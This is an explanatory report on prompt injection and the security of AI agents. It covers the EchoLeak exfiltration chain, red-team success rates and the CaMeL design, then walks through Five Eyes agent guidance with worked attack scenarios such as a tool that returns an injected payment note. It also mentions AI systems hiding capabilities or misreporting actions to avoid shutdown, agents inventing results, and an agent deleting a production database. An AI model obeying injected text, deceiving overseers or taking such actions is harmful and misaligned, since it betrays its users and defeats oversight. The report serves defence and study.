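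This fix took a long time to spread. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases but few had dealt with the risk. After a decade of break-ins, developers adopted better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. He fears that companies will repeat the pattern by building language models into most of their software before thinking about prompt injection.

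### Why a language model has no blank to fill in

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. It has no separate channel for commands. In David C's example, a recruiter's program asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that sentence just as it follows the recruiter's instructions.

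Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned a tendency to treat the marked text differently, whereas a database cannot run text that fills a blank in a query as a command.

David C describes the usual defences as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Developers try to detect injected instructions, train models to prioritise legitimate ones, or mark which text is data. He accepts that these methods help, and cites Microsoft's finding that marking the data makes attacks harder. He distrusts filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns buyers to be wary of any claim that a product can "stop" prompt injection.

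David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone tricks into using its access on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A language model can't check this reliably, so he calls it "inherently confusable". He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully removed, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

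### Building around a model that attackers can fool

If the model can still be confused, its developers have to limit what it can do when that happens. David C advises them to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He wants them to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. This advice would affect the design of the bank's email assistant in three places.

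The first is the assistant's reach. David C borrows a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Anyone can email the bank, so while the assistant reads an email it should have no tool that the bank wouldn't hand to a random member of the public. It could draft a reply, but it couldn't search other customers' accounts. (How to give an agent its own identity and permissions is a larger subject, which the agencies' advice on adopting agents covers.)

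The bank should also treat the model's output like text a stranger typed into a web form. Before displaying a reply, the program can remove links and images that would contact outside servers. If the model supplies an account number, the program should confirm that the account belongs to the customer. A developer who pastes the model's output straight into a database command makes the program vulnerable to SQL injection through that output.

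Consequential decisions belong in ordinary code rather than in the language model. When a bank customer emails to say she has moved, the model may label the email as a change of address. The bank's software should then start the usual identity check, and nothing in the email should let the sender skip it. An attacker who fools the model can trigger an unnecessary identity check but can't redirect anyone's bank statements.

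Finally, David C recommends logging enough to spot an attack, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually need several tries to get their wording right, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack.

### The German and French design principles

Germany's and France's cybersecurity agencies had reached similar conclusions four months earlier. BSI and ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2025) applies the zero-trust approach to systems built on language models. The paper is voluntary, prescribes no particular technology, and has six principles. For the bank's assistant, they might mean the following:

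- **Authentication and authorisation:** the assistant can open only the records that the current task needs.
- **Input and output restrictions:** the program checks what goes into the model and what comes out.
- **Sandboxing:** the assistant runs in isolation from the payment system.
- **Monitoring, reporting and controlling:** someone notices unusual behaviour and can shut the assistant off.
- **Threat intelligence:** the bank keeps up with new attacks.
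- **Awareness:** staff know that an email can manipulate the assistant.

The two agencies classify indirect prompt injection as a kind of evasion attack, but NIST lists it separately, so a reader comparing the documents may think they cover different threats. The agencies agree with the NCSC on the main point. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reports that they advise against blindly trusting a model's outputs or automated actions, and warn that "residual risks may remain" even if developers follow every principle. According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, the BSI similarly writes in a separate guide on evasion attacks that no "single bullet proof solution" exists.

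The approaches differ mostly in emphasis. David C relies on ordinary code to constrain the system, while BSI and ANSSI also want people involved. ANSSI's summary of the joint paper (2026) recommends making the system's decisions transparent and having humans supervise the critical ones. Supervision helps with decisions that nobody can reduce to a rule, but how much it helps depends on what the supervisor sees. An employee who approves "send the customer her statement" hasn't checked much unless the program also displays the actual recipient and attachment, taken from the pending action rather than the model's description of it. Code is better for any check that programmers can write down, because it doesn't get tired.

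### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs reported a flaw in Copilot to Microsoft and named it EchoLeak. The flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2025-32711, let an outsider make Copilot leak internal data by sending one email, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

Aim Labs called the flaw an "LLM scope violation". The boundary between text from outside the company and data inside it failed. Copilot could read both with the employee's access, so an instruction from a stranger could control how Copilot used that access.

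Several other protections should have contained the damage. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, trace how each of them failed in turn:

1. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions did not catch the email.
2. The code that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed one.
3. The software fetched images automatically, which sent data out without a click.
4. A browser rule limited which servers it could contact, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list passed the data on.

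Only the classifier had to interpret the meaning of text. The other failures were in ordinary code and settings, the kind of safeguards David C wants developers to rely on. Deterministic safeguards can therefore fail too, but programmers can find the gap in a link remover and close it permanently, while a classifier trained to catch one email may miss the next.

Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 on the standard ten-point scale. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Field Effect found no evidence that criminals had used it. For longer-term protection, Reddy and Gujral propose in *EchoLeak* that developers separate trusted from untrusted text within prompts, improve their filters and isolate the model's output.

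Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen similar leaks in about a dozen products. He looks for what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, so a designer can use them as a quick test. The unemployment office's summariser has to read private claims and strangers' letters, so the designer can only remove its internet connection, which also limits a backdoor.

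### How often the attacks work

In January 2025, NIST's unit for advanced AI, later named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests of agent hijacking, the unit's term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters an attack in the data while working on a legitimate task. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

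The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded against the model 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks aimed at the same model, developing them on some tasks in a simulated office and testing them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and chat service, although nobody had designed them for those settings. The 11% figure therefore mainly reflected how old the existing attacks were.

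CAISI also repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Average success rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each try, success within 25 tries would be practically certain, so the 80% figure implies that some attacks almost never worked. The average hides these differences, and CAISI recommends reporting each kind of attack separately. Running a malicious program was likely to succeed and very damaging, while the large theft of files rarely succeeded but would be too serious to ignore.

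Newer models resist comparable attacks much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and every model was hijacked at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but seldom the other way round. An attack discovered on one model may therefore matter to buyers of another.

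The security firm Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, now runs new rounds regularly and turns the best attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1, reports that the model failed 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The best model from another company failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most of the other companies' models failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Even at a 0.1% failure rate, an attacker who sent one malicious email to each of 1,000 inboxes could expect about one success.

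Benchmark scores also go out of date. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it reported a failure rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September document lists the same model at 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the test. Other changes to the test may account for part of the rise.

Anthropic's coding tests show a much larger effect. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then built a stronger one with longer training and more varied attacks. Each attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. The "probes" in the table are filters that check what an agent reads for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

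| Model (reasoning switched on) | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

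For Opus 5, the jump from 2.68% to 90.93% repeats CAISI's earlier finding with a much older model. Anthropic cautions that these conditions favour the attacker, who practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers seldom know their target so well, and making 200 attempts might get them caught. The probes help, but a persistent attacker still succeeds at least once in nearly every scenario.

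Anthropic also filters requests to Fable 5.1 and passes any that might involve cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model received about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijack. That is encouraging, although the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks. A bank that tests only the model named in its contract may overlook another model that answers some of its requests.

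Attacks succeeded less often outside coding. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. In a browser, with Anthropic's full set of safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios. The browser attacks were written against an older model, so they are weaker evidence of what someone targeting Fable 5.1 could do.

An attack success rate of zero needs particular care. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which no attack succeeded, and reports that an outside researcher later succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which the vendor believes no other benchmark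 has broken.

Buyers should also check which kind of injection a score refers to. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. That is one failure in 10,000 direct attempts and about one in 35 indirect attempts. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

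Developers seem to accept that they need new attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection and other laboratories are also sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the form that companies deploy.

### Guarantees by design

David C shows that nothing in a language model enforces a line between instructions and data. This is a strong argument that the flaw is permanent, but not a proof, because training might still make failures extremely rare. The 0.1% rate suggests that it can for known attacks. But OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes, and the results with stronger attackers give no sign that anyone has solved it since.

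Another line of research accepts that attackers can fool the model and tries to guarantee that a fooled model can't cause harm. The best-known design is CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, which David C cites as one of the first major publications on the approach. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL uses one model to plan, another to read, and an interpreter to carry out the plan.

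Suppose a bank employee asks the assistant to send a customer the monthly statement she requested in her latest email.

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program: open the email, find out which month she wants, fetch that statement, and send it to her.
2. The reading model sees the email but has no tools. It returns a month.
3. The interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. It records that the month came from an outside email and that the statement is private.
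4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the bank's policy. Here the policy allows a statement to go only to the address on file.

A hidden instruction in the email to send ten statements to a new address may well distort the reading model's output. But that model can only fill in the month, and the program has no step that sends anything to a new address. At worst, the customer receives her own statement for the wrong month. As with a parameterised query, the system fixes its plan before it reads the untrusted text.

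If the interpreter works correctly and the policy is right, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan or send data where the policy forbids. It doesn't guarantee that the reading model's reports are true, so it would do little for the unemployment office's summariser, which only describes an untrusted letter. The interpreter is also a weak point. It inherits features of Python that make its behaviour hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where data flows, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which suggests using a stricter language that can check the data's labels before the program runs.

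*Operationalizing CaMeL* also compares the design with an ordinary sandbox. A sandbox that lets an assistant send email can't distinguish a proper reply from one that contains stolen data, but CaMeL can because it tracks where the contents came from. CaMeL also works with a rented model, since the bank doesn't need to change the model.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that in AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while completing about as many tasks as other agents. It is likely to reduce usefulness more in a real office, where someone has to write a policy for every tool. CaMeL's guarantee protects very little if the policy is too loose. If the policy is too strict, a customer who really has moved won't get her statement until an employee steps in, and employees who have to approve dozens of exceptions a day will stop reading them.

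The design also suits some jobs much better than others. An assistant can't fix its plan in advance if the request is "deal with whatever customers ask for today", because the steps depend on the emails. The bank could write a plan for each common request, which would probably cover most of its emails, and send the rest to staff. A coding agent is harder to constrain this way because it has to read an error message or an unfamiliar file before it can decide what to do next. Gray Swan's attackers also did best in coding, so a company that uses coding agents has to rely mainly on isolating them and keeping passwords and customer data out of their reach.

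## Advice on adopting AI agents

Isolation and limited access are also central to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance by six agencies. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April 2026, and CISA did so a day later.

The agencies mainly advise organisations to start small, never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions first, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than handing it to an agent. Until methods for securing and testing agents mature, they want organisations to assume an agent may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and the ability to undo its actions over efficiency.

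Agents require more caution than chatbots because they act on their mistakes. If a chatbot misreads an invoice, an employee can ignore the answer, but an agent may pay the wrong amount before anyone checks. The guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models. These agents combine a model with software tools, outside data, a memory and a program for planning steps, and an attacker can try to get in through any of them. Some agents also create other agents to handle parts of a task.

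The agencies do not define a low-risk task, but they tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. By these criteria, drafting a purchase order is low-risk, but paying the supplier probably isn't.

### How an attacker takes over a procurement agent

The guidance sorts the risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Privilege risk arises when an agent has more access than it needs. The agencies illustrate it with an imaginary organisation:

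1. The organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers by itself. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts.
2. It reviews these permissions only once, at launch.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust whatever it does.
4. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, which the organisation had considered low-risk.
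5. Through that tool, the attacker gains the use of all the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off.
6. The logs record each action under the agent's trusted identity, so they look normal and the organisation is slow to notice.

The agencies don't explain how an attacker who controls a minor tool gains control of the agent. The attacker could steal the key or token that the agent uses to log in, if the tool holds a copy. The attacker could also deceive the agent by having the tool return text that the agent's model treats as instructions (an indirect prompt injection). For example, a tool that looks up delivery dates could instead return a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and needs $40,000 today, and the agent could pay it.

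An agent tricked into misusing its permissions is known as a "confused deputy". The attacker has no right to approve payments, but the agent does, and the finance system checks only the agent's permissions. Unlike with a stolen credential, stronger authentication of the agent won't stop the attack, because the request really does come from the agent.

### The other four classes of risk

To illustrate design and configuration risks, the agencies describe an agent that sorts customer support requests and looks up accounts. The organisation adds an outside company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its access. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored at start-up, so it reaches account functions that should require a new check each time. The agent is not isolated from the organisation's other agents, so the attacker moves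 on to those that handle billing and refunds.

In the scenario for behaviour, an agent installs security patches and can write to every part of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. The example is an odd choice, because the agent did what someone asked and the fault lay in its permissions. A shorter example in the same part of the guidance fits better. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require restarts. That failure involves no attacker, and permission checks help less, since an agent that manages updates needs access to their settings.

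The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that some AI systems have hidden their capabilities or misreported their actions to avoid being shut down. An organisation therefore can't assume that an agent that behaves well in testing will do so once deployed.

Structural risk comes from the connections between agents. In the agencies' scenario, separate agents plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks. A small flaw in the coordinating program makes them replan and pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise another agent and expose sensitive documents.

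Even ordinary mistakes build up in a chain of agents. If five agents each make an error 2% of the time and none checks the previous agent's work, about 10% of the final results will contain an error. Testing each agent separately would miss this problem, so the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for studying how the parts of a system control one another.

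The accountability scenario also involves several agents working together, for example to approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent makes a small part of the decision and keeps its own records, so the organisation can't tell which agent or design choice caused the error, and may be unable to show that it followed the rules.

### Identity and permission checks

The agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic identity and not share a key with other agents. The agent's software holds a secret key, and the organisation issues a certificate that links the matching public key to the agent's name and role. When the agent contacts the organisation's finance system, each side proves to the other that it holds the right key, a procedure called mutual TLS. The finance system then looks the agent up in a register and refuses any agent that isn't listed. The organisation regularly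 compares the register with the agents actually running, which should reveal any set up without permission.

Credentials should expire when the job is done. If the delivery-date tool had kept a copy of the procurement agent's credential from last week, the attacker could not use it. The tool's own identity wouldn't help either, because the tool has no role in the finance system. These measures would probably have stopped an attacker who relied on stolen credentials. They would not protect against the note's request for $40,000, because the deceived agent would present its own valid credential.

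The agencies overstate what mutual TLS does when they add that it ensures "non-repudiation", meaning that nobody can later deny having sent a request. The protocol lets the two ends of a connection verify each other's identity, but it leaves no signed copy of each message to show an investigator. The agencies separately recommend signing each command, which does leave a signed copy.

Permission checks limit what a deceived agent can do. Under the guidance, a central service checks every request against the current rules, and ordinary software enforces the decision regardless of the model's output. If the procurement agent's role allowed it only to read contracts, its request to change one would be denied. Payments are harder to control because approving them is the agent's job. The organisation needs a narrower rule, such as allowing payment only against a matching purchase order and only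 to a bank account that an employee has verified. That rule would block the $40,000 payment to a new account even if the note convinced the agent.

A permission check must also cover the person making the request. The patching agent had permission to delete the firewall logs, so a check on the agent alone would have let the insider's request through. A safer rule permits an action only if both the agent and the person behind the request are allowed to perform it. This resembles the NCSC's earlier advice to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The joint guidance calls for a record of what each agent delegated and to which agent, with an expiry time on each delegation. But it doesn't explain how to preserve the original requester's identity through a long chain of agents, where a designer is most likely to lose track of it.

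### Tools, approval and separation

An agent should be able to use only tools and versions on an approved list, which the organisation rechecks regularly. One reason is that attackers publish malicious tools under lookalike names, as they do with software libraries. Models also tend to pick the tool with the more persuasive description, so the agencies want descriptions in a plain standard form.

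An approved list would have protected the procurement agent if the attacker had substituted a tampered version of the delivery-date tool, but not if the attacker had broken into the supplier's server and left the tool's name and version unchanged. The agencies' advice to validate what tools send back covers the second case better. If ordinary code accepts only a date from this tool, the attacker's note never reaches the model, and the attacker can at most supply a false delivery date.

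Rajeev Raghunarayan of the security vendor Averlon, quoted by Information Security Buzz, agrees with the guidance's emphasis on permissions but thinks network access deserves equal attention. An agent that can't complete a task on its own may download a program to do it. A list of approved tools therefore offers little protection unless the organisation also blocks the agent from downloading others.

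The agencies want a person to approve consequential actions before they happen, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. A payment to a new bank account should also need it. An employee who phoned the supplier on a number already on file would have uncovered the fraud, whether the attacker had stolen a credential or deceived the agent.

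Approval before an agent acts matters because agents work fast. An agent at the start-up PocketOS deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. The joint guidance also recommends live monitoring with the ability to interrupt an agent, but nobody could have reacted in time to prevent the PocketOS deletion.

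People can't approve everything, however. If the procurement agent makes 400 payments a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 13 hours. The organisation would have to reserve checks for cases such as new suppliers, changed bank details and large sums. It should apply the limit on sums to each supplier's weekly total, because an attacker can easily split a large payment into small ones.

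The agencies propose that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agents that run on the same model and read the same text are weak reviewers of one another, because anything that misleads one may also mislead the others.

Separating agents limits how far an attack can spread. The agencies suggest dividing work among an orchestrator, a reader and an actuator. In the procurement example, the reader would handle emails and tools but have no access to money. The actuator could make payments but would receive only a form with a supplier, an amount and an order number. An attacker who controlled the delivery-date tool could deceive only the reader. The separation fails if the actuator pays whatever the reader puts on the form, so the handover needs its own checks.

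### Increasing autonomy in stages

The agencies advise organisations to widen an agent's access only as evidence of good performance accumulates, and to narrow it again after failures. The procurement agent might begin in a sandbox with made-up invoices. It could then propose payments for employees to make, and later pay small amounts to established suppliers by itself.

This wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack, since an attacker can compromise a tool long after a careful launch. But it would have limited the loss if the attack had come early, and it would have forced the organisation to review the agent's permissions at each stage rather than only once, as in the scenario.

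The agencies concede that tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They say these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An organisation therefore can't be very confident that its agent is reliable enough to be given more autonomy. It is sensible to extend autonomy first to actions that someone can undo, such as ordering office chairs, where a mistaken order can be cancelled. Payments are riskier because the bank may never recover money sent to a criminal.

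### Logs that explain what happened

In the procurement scenario, the log entry would correctly state that the agent approved a payment, but that would barely help investigators. They need to know who made the original request, which tools the agent used, what those tools returned and what the agent did next. With that record, they would see that the $40,000 payment followed a strange reply from the delivery-date tool.

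The agencies recommend keeping a unified log of all exchanges between agents and recording changes to identities and privileges. Agents should work where they can't alter the logs, and a person should review any request to delete log entries before an agent acts on it. The review requirement would have stopped the insider who asked the patching agent to clean up the firewall logs.

Keeping good records is harder with agents than with ordinary software. An agent may produce pages of reasoning for one small action, much of it repetitive, and its tools may do things outside the monitored system. Investigators can't rely on repeating the task to see what went wrong, because the same request may lead to different actions. An agent may also give a wrong account of its reasons, so the agencies suggest comparing its stated intentions with what it did and checking its reports against separate system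 logs.

The agencies want organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. For a procurement agent, for example, that should be a named manager with the authority to switch it off.

### What organisations did with agents in 2026

Organisations were already using agents for higher-risk work when the guidance advised limiting them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support mission-critical work. The NSA, which co-wrote the guidance, is part of the Department of War, which has been among the keenest adopters of agents.

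In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described plans to introduce Google's agents across a workforce of three million. The agents would start on unclassified networks and later move to classified and top-secret ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that by 23 April, a week before the guidance came out, staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks. Many of these probably do routine office work, but giving each one its own identity, reviewed permissions and a responsible manager would still be an enormous job.

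Other plans are not low-risk. The department's AI strategy calls for agents that support battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, according to Defense Mirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy*. In September its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, and the worry he stressed was a shortage of computing capacity (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

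Army Cyber Command is the most informative case. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, with nearly a dozen staff, which first built agents for a handful of jobs, including data engineer and exploitation analyst (someone who looks for ways into a target's network). By October the task force had planned an entire network-protection team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said the agents first train and operate in a sandbox, where humans check their work and retrain them, and over time let them into the Army's part of the military network. The command treats each agent like a human operator with basic skills, limits what it can do, and loosens those limits as it learns.

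Defending a military network is a sensitive task, so using agents for it departs from the agencies' central advice. The command does follow their advice on staged autonomy and human oversight quite closely. Eubank said none of the agents had strayed, which is encouraging, but that assessment relies on the command's own monitoring of a programme about six months old.

Adoption of AI agents outside defence is uneven. FedTech's *How Agentic AI in Government Can Transform Federal Operations* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Labor use agents, and cites a finding that 82% of government organisations have deployed them. That figure comes from research for Salesforce, which sells agents, and "deployed" may cover anything from a small trial to use across a whole department. Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing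 tasks to AI agents* cites Australia's National AI Centre, which found that 43% of the country's small businesses use AI but almost none use agents. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes firms limiting agents' autonomy for fear that they will go rogue.

### Caution or speed

Britain's NCSC, which co-wrote the guidance, has urged caution more strongly since its publication. On 4 August 2026 it warned that recent incidents, in which advanced models took unauthorised actions during tests on the open internet, showed the need for stronger safeguards and continuous oversight, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. On 20 August it issued advice on sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, as an interim measure until formal guidance replaces it, according to Infosecurity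 Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also wants every organisation to be able to shut an agent down quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

The NCSC advises that an agent isn't ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, a test that ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly* highlights. This test is more practical than a ban on sensitive tasks because it covers the organisation's abilities as well as the task. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 CISA, the NSA and NIST's centre for advanced AI published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents.

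Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, is the most prominent advocate of moving faster. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a January 2026 memo in which he told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also described obstacles to testing and authorising new systems as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth was writing about military AI in general, months before the guidance existed, but an organisation that took his view could hardly limit its agents to low-risk work.

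Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the department's research directorate, told DefenseScoop that agents and other AI tools save hours of drudgery. His department had lost many experienced people and still had their work to do. He said one understaffed team had used the department's AI platform to write its best report to Congress in five years. This is one official's anecdote about a report he didn't name, but it shows that work may go undone if an organisation waits for better security methods, a risk the guidance barely addresses.

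The argument for speed is strongest in network defence, because intruders already use agents and won't wait for the standards to mature. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for this purpose, according to SecurityWeek. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* maintains that defenders can do much to unlock the potential of agents, but can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders can tolerate fewer mistakes. An intruder may not care if their agent crashes a hospital's server, but the hospital can't accept the same mistake from an agent it installed for protection.

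The guidance leaves some room for using agents in sensitive work. Its introduction restricts them to low-risk tasks, but its conclusion recommends *beginning* with those tasks. It also gives rules for approving high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. The restriction makes most sense as a default for organisations that haven't yet put the controls in place. Army Cyber Command can assign people to check and retrain each agent. A state unemployment office with two security specialists probably can't, so it might let an agent remind claimants about missing documents but keep it away from decisions on whether to pay them.

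## AI in the control systems of critical infrastructure

In a waterworks or a power station, software operates physical equipment, so a wrong command can cut off a town's water or injure someone within minutes, whereas an office can usually correct a wrong payment later. Engineers call the computers that monitor or control such equipment operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) found in offices.

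The main guidance on AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published on 3 December 2025. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, including the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Canada and Germany. The guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns machine learning, language models and AI agents.

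### From sensor to screen

Suppose a water company's pumping station has to keep the water in a hilltop tank between 3 and 5 metres deep.

1. A sensor measures the depth and sends the reading to a controller.
2. The controller, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller, compares the reading with the two limits. It starts the pump below 3 metres and stops it above 5.
3. A motor switch carries out the command. The next reading tells the controller what happened, and the loop begins again.
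4. A supervisory system collects readings from all the company's stations and displays them on a screen, where an operator can change the limits or run a pump by hand.
5. A database called a historian stores the readings for engineers to study later.

If the screen goes dark, the controller keeps running the pump. Many plants also have a separate safety system that takes one simple action when a measurement reaches a dangerous level. Here, a float switch near the top of the tank could cut power to the pump even if the controller had failed.

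Operational technology (OT) engineers put physical safety first, then keeping the process running, and secrecy last, because a false reading or a stopped pump may do a great deal of harm, while a stolen list of tank levels does little. Office staff can disconnect a computer when they suspect a break-in, or patch and restart it when they learn of a flaw, but a water company can't casually do either to a controller that fills the only tank serving a hospital.

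Network diagrams and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years, so CISA and its partners tell operators to prioritize keeping them secret. Pressures and flow rates normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain them for much longer.

### Where plants use AI

The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels.

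| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supplying the data that models learn from |
| 1 | Controllers | Small trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory system for one process, with operators' screens | Spotting early signs of faulty equipment and alerting the operator |
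| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance; recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; searching plant and office data for signs of an attack |

Predictive models, which typically run at levels 0 to 3, use past measurements to estimate a specific quantity, such as the chance that a bearing will fail. Language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. An error at levels 4 and 5 usually produces a bad report, which somebody can question, whereas a model at level 1 may affect the equipment before anyone has seen its output.

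Infrastructure operators had mostly added AI to work that was already partly automated, and expected more complex uses later, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). In September 2026 the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, backed wider use of AI to defend critical infrastructure, but urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents working there, as Starks (2026) reports in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*.

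### The four principles

CISA and its partners give operators four principles:

1. Understand AI. Learn its particular risks, agree with suppliers on who is responsible for what, and train staff to check its output.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task. Compare it with established tools first, and work out what data it needs and what the vendor will do with that data.
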